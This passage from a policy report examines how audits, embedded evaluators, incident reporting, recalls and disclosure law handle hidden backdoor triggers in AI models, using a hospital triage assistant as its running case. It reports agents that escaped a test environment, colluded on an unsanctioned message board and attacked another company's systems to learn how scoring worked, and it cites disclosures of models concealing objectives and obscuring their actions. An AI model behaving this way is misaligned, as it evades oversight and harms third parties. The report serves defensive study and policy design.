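California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 and will phase it in during 2027 and 2028. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

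| Law | Who must check from outside | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Evaluators whom the developer appoints | The model, for systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing, though the developer must describe how it uses third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing, though the developer must describe how it uses third parties |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | An auditor whom the developer hires each year | Whether the company met its framework and reporting duties |

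Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the California and New York provisions on third parties as a policy commitment in the developer's own words. A developer in those states could publish a sentence about outside testing and choose how much testing to do.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, but the Act does not require a verdict on the model itself.

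The audit can still cover the model indirectly, because a developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as write it. If the framework commits the developer to scanning every released model for hidden triggers, the auditor must check whether the scans took place. Without such a commitment, the auditor can sign a favourable report even if nobody has searched for triggers, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

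Of the subjects the framework must cover, the closest to a backdoor is the protection of unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This would cover an employee who secretly retrains a model, but it might not cover an outsider who plants poisoned data on a public website, because the developer's own authorised training run then changes the weights. It would not cover a secret loyalty ordered by the chief executive, since the people in charge had authorised it.

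The framework covers only *catastrophic risk*, which the Act defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A coding agent with a trigger for attacking power stations could fit this definition, but a triage model that harms one patient a week across many hospitals probably would not, because the injuries would not come from a single incident.

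The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act does not specify whether these include the weights, but an auditor who has to verify a promised scan has a good argument for needing them to repeat it. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Even state officials who ask for the report receive a redacted copy, so they may not see details of a security weakness the auditor found.

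The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers, who may worry more about the publication of a bad audit.

### What the company frameworks promise

Illinois will audit companies against their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of them on outside evaluation. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's includes them in its risk assessments "as appropriate", and OpenAI's commits it to working with third parties "when available and feasible". An auditor would find it hard to show that a company had broken any of these promises, since the company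 decides what is appropriate or feasible.

A risk report can give an auditor more to check than a framework can, because it makes claims about particular models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, argues that the expected harm from undetected, context-dependent misbehaviour in its models is low. An auditor could ask which triggers the supporting tests would have missed and whether anyone measured the detection rate of the inspection methods.

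To assess safeguards against hidden triggers, the auditor should check each framework and risk report for separate commitments on sabotage by the model, secret loyalties, poisoned data and tampering by insiders. A commitment on one does little to address the others. For instance, stopping a model from copying its own weights does not stop an employee from adding mislabelled medical records to its training data.

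The auditor should also check whether the company has specified which results would make it act. No audit could show that a company had broken a commitment such as "We take data integrity seriously." A usable commitment would be "If a scan flags a model and we can reproduce the behaviour, we will not release that version until an outside laboratory has examined it." The company also needs a rule for flags that nobody can reproduce, since most flags are likely to be false alarms.

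### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much auditors take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
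| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

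Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels cannot currently be achieved, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilot audits to change this. One technical difficulty is that an auditor who does not trust the company must confirm that its logs are complete and that it did no undeclared training. The proofs of training described earlier cannot yet do this for a frontier model.

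Even AAL-4 would not rule out a hidden trigger. An auditor can look for signs of deception, where the company conceals something it knows, by comparing the company's statements with its internal messages, computing records and staff interviews. The auditor will find no mention there of a trigger that the company does not know about. A developer that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents could answer every question truthfully and pass.

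| Who knows about the trigger | What might expose it |
|---|---|
| Senior managers | Internal messages, unexplained training runs, a whistleblower |
| One employee | Access logs, missing approvals, a sudden change between saved versions |
| Only an outsider who poisoned the data | A search of the training data, a scan of the weights |
| Nobody, because it arose by accident | Tests on realistic inputs, a scan of the weights |

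Suppose that 1% of frontier models have a hidden trigger and that senior managers know about the trigger in one in ten of those models. An audit that perfectly ruled out deception by management, and did nothing else, would lower the chance that a model has a trigger from 1% to about 0.9%. The access needed for such an audit would be more useful than this small reduction implies, because the auditor could also use it to search the data and the weights. But the detection rate of that search would have to be established separately, because the AAL would not provide it.

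Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, since developers change their systems constantly. This matters for a model behind an online service because the developer can replace it overnight, and a scan of the old weights is no evidence about whether the new ones were trained on poisoned examples.

### Evaluators inside the company

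Most outside evaluators have tested models through the same kind of interface that customers use. In an *embedded assessment*, evaluators work inside the AI company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues compare this to the on-site inspections that regulators carry out at banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

The evaluation organisation METR carried out the first such exercise in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The exercise covered only part of the monitoring, and it tested whether the company would notice an agent misbehaving, not whether a model contained a trigger.

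The second followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

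Charnock and colleagues describe serious limits on this work. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being unable to query the model would be especially damaging in a search for a hidden trigger, because an investigator who suspects that a phrase is the trigger needs to test it.

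Neither assessment was designed to find hidden triggers, so neither shows how well embedded evaluators would find them. Both do show that companies can admit outsiders to sensitive systems. Unlike an evaluator who only sends prompts from outside, an embedded evaluator could trace a document from a website into the training data, see who approved a change and ask why a filter was off one weekend.

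The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessments run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. They would cover how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and the alignment of its models throughout development. The evaluator would keep editorial control of the reports, and the company could redact only sensitive information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that failed, eventually to a government body.

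Alignment checks throughout development could help with triggers if they include intermediate versions of the model. Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments as an option, but not as part of their minimum. These assessments should be part of the minimum for tampering by insiders, because an employee who expects an audit of the access logs can clear away the evidence beforehand, as PIP's staff did before TÜV's visits.

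### The case against mandatory audits

The most immediate objection is that there are too few auditors. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the AI Office was still asking experts in June 2026 what qualifications outside evaluators should have.

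There is a shortage of auditors, but it may be manageable because the laws cover few companies. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for three months a year, the work would occupy 20 people full-time. Training those 20 before 2028 seems possible, though developers will compete for the same people and can pay them more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms pool their specialists, and propose an accreditation programme to help companies identify competent auditors.

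Capture of auditors is harder to prevent. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and from agreeing to payments that depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whom to hire next year, much as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also come to see things as the staff do.

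Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and auditor pay that does not depend on the company. A state could go further by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee itself. When the Commission appoints its own experts for an evaluation, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, which is stricter than the Illinois rule.

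Critics also fear that audits will become box-ticking. An auditor can confirm that a company has a data integrity policy, a named officer and a signed record for each training run without learning whether the data are clean. The Illinois law makes this likely because it rewards companies whose documents agree with each other. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that does so for auditors of American public companies. Such a body could plant a known trigger in a copy of a model, or an unapproved change in a copy of the logs, and check whether the auditor notices.

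Audits create security risks because anyone with access to the weights could steal them, and anyone who can change them could add a backdoor. Auditors should therefore have read-only access to the original weights and make any changes on a copy that the developer later deletes. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on site, and the Code lets developers run background checks on auditors. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work is more secure than remote access. Developers could use security rules to obstruct an audit, so auditors should have to list every refused request in their reports.

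AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Their support weakens the claim that audits are intolerable, though Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that some industry groups still opposed the audit. These companies may accept outside scrutiny, or they may expect an audit of their own promises to be easy to pass.

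On balance, all but one of the objections are better arguments for designing audits carefully than for not doing them. The exception is that a compliance audit may do more harm than good if the public takes it as proof that a model has no hidden triggers. A buyer like the triage maker might drop its own safeguards because the developer had "passed". The auditor can prevent this by stating in the summary whether anyone searched the model for hidden triggers, and how.

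### An audit scope for hidden triggers

An audit that bears on hidden triggers would combine checks on the company with checks on the model.

| Subject | What the auditor does | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Compares the stored data with the logged hashes, and plants harmless "poisoned" samples to test the filters | Poison unlike the planted samples |
| Changes to the model | Traces the released file back through every training stage, and matches each change to two approvals | Two people who conspire, or an order from the top |
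| The model itself | Scans the released version and several earlier ones, using a method with a measured detection rate | Triggers of a kind that the method misses |
| Test recognition | Checks whether the model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is testing it | A trigger unrelated to tests |
| Decisions | Finds every flag from the past year and what the company did about it | Flags that nobody recorded |

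Auditors usually work from samples, but a sample is unlikely to catch a single act of tampering. If a developer made 100,000 changes in a year and one was unapproved, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Software should therefore compare every change with its approval, and the auditor should test that software.

Filters need large tests too. To claim with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 0.1% of documents like the planted ones, the auditor has to plant about 3,000 documents, and the filter has to catch them all. The developer must remove every planted document before training, including any the filter missed.

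The auditor, not the developer, should choose which model versions and dates to examine. The blind trials with planted triggers described earlier can measure the scan's detection rate.

No current law requires all of this. The Commission could ask for most of it when evaluating a model with systemic risk. An Illinois auditor will have to check any of these items that a developer has written into its framework, so the easiest time to add them is before the first audits in 2028.

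As a customer, the triage maker could also make the audit report a condition of its contract with the developer. The maker has no file to hash when it uses an online service, so the contract should also require the developer to identify the version that answers each request and to give notice before replacing it.

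## Limiting harm from a trigger that was missed

Neither audits nor inspections can rule out a hidden trigger in the triage assistant, so its approval should come with conditions that limit the harm if there is one. Because nobody can say in advance what the trigger would be, the conditions have to cover what the assistant may do, who checks its ratings and how quickly a hospital can stop using it.

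### Conditions of use

The easiest condition to meet is to keep the assistant's permissions narrow. It needs to read a record and return a rating, but not to discharge patients, edit records or send messages. A hospital could also let the assistant raise, but never lower, the urgency rating that reception staff assigned. A heart attack patient whose record contained the trigger phrase would then keep the receptionist's rating, although patients the assistant had moved up could still be seen first.

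The independent check is the nurse's blind assessment from the draft certificate, which applies the idea of software independence to each patient.

Logs should let an investigator reconstruct any rating. The AI Act will require hospitals and providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for a trigger that affects few patients. The certificate should require logs to be kept for as long as the product is in use. Each entry should include the exact text the model received, the hash of the model file, the rating, the nurse's assessment and the time of each. A summary of the patient's record is not enough, because it might leave out the trigger phrase.

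Staged release limits how many patients a fault can reach before anyone notices it. The EU's Code of Practice lists staged access among possible safety measures for general-purpose models, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The triage maker could start with one hospital for three months, then add four, then the rest. The early hospitals should receive letters from different clinics, since a stock line in one clinic's letters may never appear in another's. Staging does not help if the trigger is a date after the last stage.

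The hospital also needs a tested way to withdraw the assistant. At least once a year, it should switch the assistant off without warning and time how long staff take to return to triage without it. Going back to the previous version is a poor substitute, because both versions probably come from the same base model and could contain the same trigger.

### Expected harm with and without the nurse

The following calculation covers one hospital for one year, and all its inputs are assumptions.

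| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Patients who need immediate care | 1,000 |
| Share of them whom the assistant rates non-urgent through ordinary error | 2% |
| Share of records with the trigger phrase, which always works | 5% |
| Chance that the model has this trigger | 1% |
| Share of these errors that a nurse catches without seeing the rating | 90% |
| Chance that an uncaught error causes death or lasting harm | 10% |

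If n patients need immediate care, the assistant underrates a share u of them, the nurse catches a share c of those errors, and an uncaught error does serious harm with probability h, the expected number of patients harmed is

n × u × (1 − c) × h

Without the trigger, u is 2%. With it, u is 5% plus 2% of the remaining 95%, or 6.9%.

| Patients seriously harmed per year | No trigger | Trigger | Average, at a 1% chance of a trigger |
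|---|---|---|---|
| No nurse check | 2.0 | 6.9 | 2.05 |
| Nurse assesses without seeing the rating | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Nurse accepts the rating in 80% of cases | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.68 |

Most of the expected benefit of the nurse's check comes from catching ordinary errors, so the check can be worth having even for a hospital that considers a trigger very unlikely. The average also doesn't show that a trigger could cause injuries at many hospitals at once. If 100 hospitals used the same file and received the same phrase, they would all have the extra injuries in the same year.

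The check is expensive. If the assistant rates 40,000 patients a year as non-urgent and each assessment takes five minutes, the check takes about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time nurses. A hospital manager might reasonably question whether the assistant is still worth using, since its remaining benefit is that patients it rates as urgent go straight to a doctor.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the nurse comes to defer to the assistant. A nurse who accepts the rating in 80% of cases, and catches 90% of the errors in the rest, catches only 18% of all errors. This deference would not be surprising, because on these assumptions an ordinary year has 20 dangerous errors among 40,000 non-urgent ratings, so the nurse would have reason to overrule the assistant for only about one in 2,000 of these patients.

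The software should hide the assistant's rating until the nurse has entered an assessment, because reminding nurses not to rely on the assistant is a weak remedy. The hospital should also run drills with simulated patients whose ratings have been deliberately set too low. If nurses catch all of 29 such errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like those. The drills should include hard cases, because a reassuring referral letter that contains the trigger phrase might mislead the nurse as well as the assistant.

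### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, following a written plan. The nurses' assessments are well suited to this. Under the assumptions above, nurses who don't see the ratings would catch about 4.5 dangerous errors per quarter without the trigger and 15.5 with it. If the maker investigated whenever a hospital reported ten or more, it would raise a false alarm in under 2% of quarters and would detect the trigger in its first quarter about 95% of the time.

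If the nurses deferred, they would report about one error per quarter without the trigger and three with it, and the maker would almost never investigate. Patients would therefore lose the protection of the nurses' checks, and the maker would lose the warning from their reports. Even good monitoring would miss a trigger that affects one patient in 100,000.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

When the European Union postponed most of the high-risk rules in July 2026, it kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for the monitoring rules in Article 72 and the incident-reporting rules in Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists both duties as in force. They may have little practical effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and systems already on sale are exempt until their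 design changes significantly. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. They run from the day the provider, or in some cases the hospital, becomes aware of the incident, and the provider can send an incomplete report first. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report under Article 55, which sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds specific deadlines, which are listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The three American state laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident" but set different deadlines. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's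 rule.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Must they report a trigger found before any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Nobody; the provider keeps records | None | No, but the provider should record and analyse it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
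| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developer to the AI Office | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Only if it involves a serious security breach |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Rarely |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developer to an office in the financial regulator | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Rarely |
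| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developer to the emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Rarely |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only incidents that directly or indirectly lead to harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications as malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A wrong triage rating can therefore qualify even if nobody knows its cause. A trigger that the maker discovers in its laboratory has not led to harm, so Article 73 does not cover it.

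Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. An intruder altering a model's weights would probably count as one, but poisoned text on a public website might not. Final reports must include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, but only in connection with an incident that happened.

The definition of a critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows why the state laws would rarely apply before harm occurs. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Only one category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A secret loyalty might qualify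 if the model concealed it from the developer's monitoring, but a phrase that delays patients would not. The 24-hour rule has the same limit because it also applies only to critical safety incidents.

Only a handful of models exceed the state laws' computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

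The triage assistant's most important reporting duty is in the Medical Device Regulation, because Article 73 leaves injuries from medical devices to that law and requires device makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident as a malfunction that led, or "might have led or might lead", to death or serious deterioration in health. A reproducible trigger in a product already on sale would probably meet that definition before it hurt anyone. The maker would have at most 15 days to report it, and would also have to report any corrective action in hospitals, normally before taking it.

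Article 20 of the AI Act is a partial equivalent. It requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to inform the authorities and any notified body that certified the system. But the EU has postponed this article, among others.

Frontier developers should have to report a trigger before it causes harm, because other companies may already have built products on the same model. Requiring reports only for triggers that a second team has reproduced would avoid most false alarms. The main objection to a reporting rule is that false alarms would overwhelm regulators, since most models that a scanner flags have no trigger. The reports should be confidential at first, because anyone who learns the trigger phrase can use it.

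### After a trigger is found

Suppose a nurse notices that the assistant has underrated several patients whose letters came from the same clinic, and the maker confirms that a stock phrase is the cause. The hospital should stop using the assistant immediately. This does not destroy evidence as long as nobody deletes or updates the model file. Within the same hour, staff should copy the model file, its hash, the settings, the logs and the patients' records to storage that nobody can overwrite.

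The maker should then notify the authority before it tries to repair the system. Under both Article 73 and the Medical Device Regulation, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain data, but this power does not cover medical devices, so the certificate should require the maker to retain it. Article 73 gives the national authority seven days after a report to take appropriate measures.

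Tracing should cover both weights and data. The maker has to check every version it has sold, and its supplier has to check every model built from the same base, including compressed copies. Models trained on the same poisoned text, or on the affected model's output, can have the trigger without sharing any weights. Once investigators know the trigger phrase, they can test each suspect model on a few dozen records, with and without the phrase.

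No provision described here requires the triage maker to warn other companies that use its base model. Warnings to the triage maker are also unreliable. The European Parliament and Council added a duty for the original provider of an AI system to disclose known failure modes to any company that turns it into a high-risk system, but the provider can avoid this duty by stating that nobody may use its system that way. Developers who have signed the Code must at least give outsiders a way to report incidents and must monitor research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

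The choice between repair and recall depends on where the trigger came from. If it came from the maker's own fine-tuning records, the maker can remove those records and fine-tune the original base model again. If it was in the base model, the maker needs a different one. If nobody can find the source, the maker should recall the assistant until it has a replacement. Deleting the trigger phrase from incoming records is only a stopgap, because it doesn't remove other wordings.

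### Evidence of repair

The maker may prefer to fine-tune the existing model on records that pair the phrase with correct ratings. If the phrase then causes no failures in a test of 100 records, it could still cause them in up to 3% of records overall. The model may also have learned to ignore only that exact wording. If investigators found only a phrase similar to the trigger, fine-tuning could stop the model from responding to that phrase but leave the real trigger working, as adversarial training sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*. An attacker who planted one phrase may also have planted others.

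A regulator should ask for the following evidence before it certifies a repaired model:

1. **Cause:** records that show where the trigger came from, and that the new version leaves out that source.
2. **The known phrase:** 3,000 urgent cases, each rated with and without the phrase, and no case in which the phrase lowers the rating. This limits the failure rate on such cases to about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.
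3. **Other wordings:** tests with variants that an independent laboratory wrote and did not show to the people who made the repair.
4. **A trial of the repair method:** the laboratory plants similar triggers in 59 clean copies of a comparable model, gives the maker the same kind of clue it had in the real case, and checks the copies after repair. If no trigger survives, the method probably fails on fewer than 5% of triggers like these.
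5. **Everything else:** a new scan and a new test of ordinary errors, since a repair can make the model worse at triage.

If the maker replaces the base model, the trial of the repair method is unnecessary, but the other evidence is still useful because the new base could contain the same poisoned data. The repaired file has a new hash, so it needs a new certificate, and the maker should release it in stages again.

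### Recalling open-weight copies

Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. The developer can take down the official file and publish a warning with its hash. A sharing site such as Hugging Face can remove identical copies by matching that hash, but fine-tuned and compressed versions have different hashes, and their owners may not have recorded which model they built on. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but copies on other people's computers will remain after the order. If the model runs as an online service, the developer can withdraw it from all customers the same day.

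Authorities have more control over products. A national authority can order the triage maker to recall its assistant, and the AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system where it is installed. A recall works only if the maker knows which hospitals have which file. The certificate should require a current list of installations with the hash of each installed file, a contact at each hospital who can switch the assistant off at any hour, and a person at the maker who follows security notices about the base model. A yearly recall drill would show how many hospitals the maker can reach in a day.

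## What developers may claim and must disclose

A maker choosing a base model, or a hospital choosing a triage assistant, relies heavily on the seller's description. Several laws punish sellers who overstate a product's safety. These laws protect different people, and most predate modern AI.

### The law on overstated claims

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Roughly, a statement is material if it could affect someone's decision. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, so the exception would probably not help an executive who sincerely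 thought a model had no hidden triggers but never asked whether anyone had scanned for them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception while narrowing the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The ban is hard to enforce because outsiders seldom know what a developer knew. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. Employees can partly make up for this because, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, the law protects those who alert the authorities to misleading statements about a framework. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, so a freelance specialist who scanned a model and then saw the company misreport the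 result would not be covered.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm if the claim is wrong, the cost of better evidence and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that cites a particular kind of proof, as in "laboratory tests show", must have that proof. The FTC therefore does not need to find a backdoor in a model to act against an unsupported claim that the model has none.

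In December 2024, the FTC acted against a similar claim. It accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of advertising the software as free of gender and racial bias without evidence. IntelliVision had also claimed that nobody could fool the system with a photograph. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent tests on general text had put the figure at 53%, and that Workado had trained the detector only on academic writing. A backdoor scanner tested only on fixed trigger phrases could likewise be less accurate than advertised on other triggers.

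In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims to consumers, including claims that are literally true but deceptive in their overall presentation. A court or authority can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. A separate directive on misleading advertising applies the same evidence rule to sales to businesses, including hospitals. The Medical Device Regulation also forbids the maker of the triage tool from misleading users about safety by failing to mention a likely risk.

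Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement. Buyers can sue if it contains a false statement of material fact or a misleading omission, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court applied this rule to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

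### Four sentences about the same model

Suppose a frontier developer wants to reassure the triage maker and puts one of four sentences in its safety report, advertising and registration statement. The fourth sentence uses invented results.

| Sentence | SB 53, if the subject is catastrophic risk | FTC and EU advertising rules | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is free of backdoors." | Misleading, and hard to defend as reasonable | Unsupported, even if it happens to be true | A statement of fact, so sincerity is no defence if it is false |
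| "We found no backdoors." | Misleading if the developer hardly looked | Implies a search that could have found some | True, but may mislead by leaving out how weak the search was |
| "We believe the model is safe." | Exempt only if the belief was reasonable | May imply evidence that the developer lacks | An opinion, which the *Omnicare* test covers |
| "Laboratory L had the weights but not the training data. Its scan found nothing. In blind trials, the scan flagged 42 of 60 planted triggers and none of 59 clean models." | Easiest to defend | Supported, if the trial records exist | Statements of fact that the company can check |

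The second sentence is probably the most tempting, because a developer can make it true by searching badly. Suppose the developer knows that its scan detects only 10% of the triggers a careful attacker would use. In the earlier example, a clean result from such a scan lowered the chance of a trigger from 1% to 0.95%. Most buyers would take "we found no backdoors" to mean much more than that. A developer that knowingly left out the 10% figure would have a weak defence under any of these laws.

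The statement "We believe the model is safe" has the opposite difficulty, because "safe" is so vague that a court might dismiss the statement as sales talk. A developer can't rely on a court doing so, especially when no one else has seen the weights, because customers will reasonably assume that the developer has examined them.

Even the fourth sentence can mislead, since the overall detection rate can be high when the rate for some kinds of trigger is poor. The laboratory might also have run three scans and reported only the one that found nothing.

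### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Registration statements show how a developer describes undetected misbehaviour when shareholders can sue over the wording. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that misaligned models it uses internally could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future ones. A hidden trigger could also get into a model this way, without an outside attacker.

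Other passages concern oversight more generally. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* a warning that models may work too fast for human reviewers to monitor. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic also told investors AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

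Anthropic's safety documents are more definite. Developers publish a *system card* with a new model, describing its tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says a card with the right contents satisfies SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues from test results to a conclusion. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. It said it did "not believe" this implied a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions, and rated the overall risk as very low. Redwood Research quotes a stronger conclusion from Anthropic's April update, that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment ...".

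Read literally, that is a claim that things nobody has found are absent, so it is closer to "free of backdoors" than to "no backdoors found". It fits badly with the later warning to investors that measurement may get worse. Anthropic had used more modest wording in its February risk report, where one heading refers to "limited context-dependent misalignment".

The difference could reflect the documents' timing and purposes rather than Anthropic telling investors one thing and the public another. The documents are six months apart, and the company's published view changed in between. A news story carried by Webull reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of what models had done in cybersecurity evaluations. Lawyers also write risk factors to cover anything that might go wrong, while a risk report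 has to reach a conclusion.

Neither is a good substitute for measurements. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. A hospital reading them would still not learn how often Anthropic's methods find a planted trigger. Results for individual models, such as Anthropic's figures on test awareness in Mythos 5.2, can be more useful.

Critics disagree about what Anthropic's S-1 filing lacks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) calls for a second prospectus on risks to the public. There is a good legal reason for a separate document, because a fault that injures one patient a week could be immaterial to the shareholders of a very large company.

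### A model disclosure statement

A disclosure rule could require a short statement in a fixed form for each model version. The triage maker would publish one for its assistant, and the developer of the base model another. Each statement would have a public part and a confidential annex for the regulator and the assessor.

| Subject | Public part | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Methods tried | Every method, including those that failed or gave awkward results | Code, settings and the score that counts as a flag |
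| Access given | Whether inspectors had the weights, activations and training data, for how long, and what the developer refused | Names of staff and internal systems |
| Results on planted test triggers | Detection rate for each broad kind of trigger, false-alarm rate, and the number of models behind each | The triggers themselves, until the laboratory retires them |
| Untested conditions | Broad gaps, such as "no records in Polish and no dates after 2029" | Gaps specific enough to guide an attacker |
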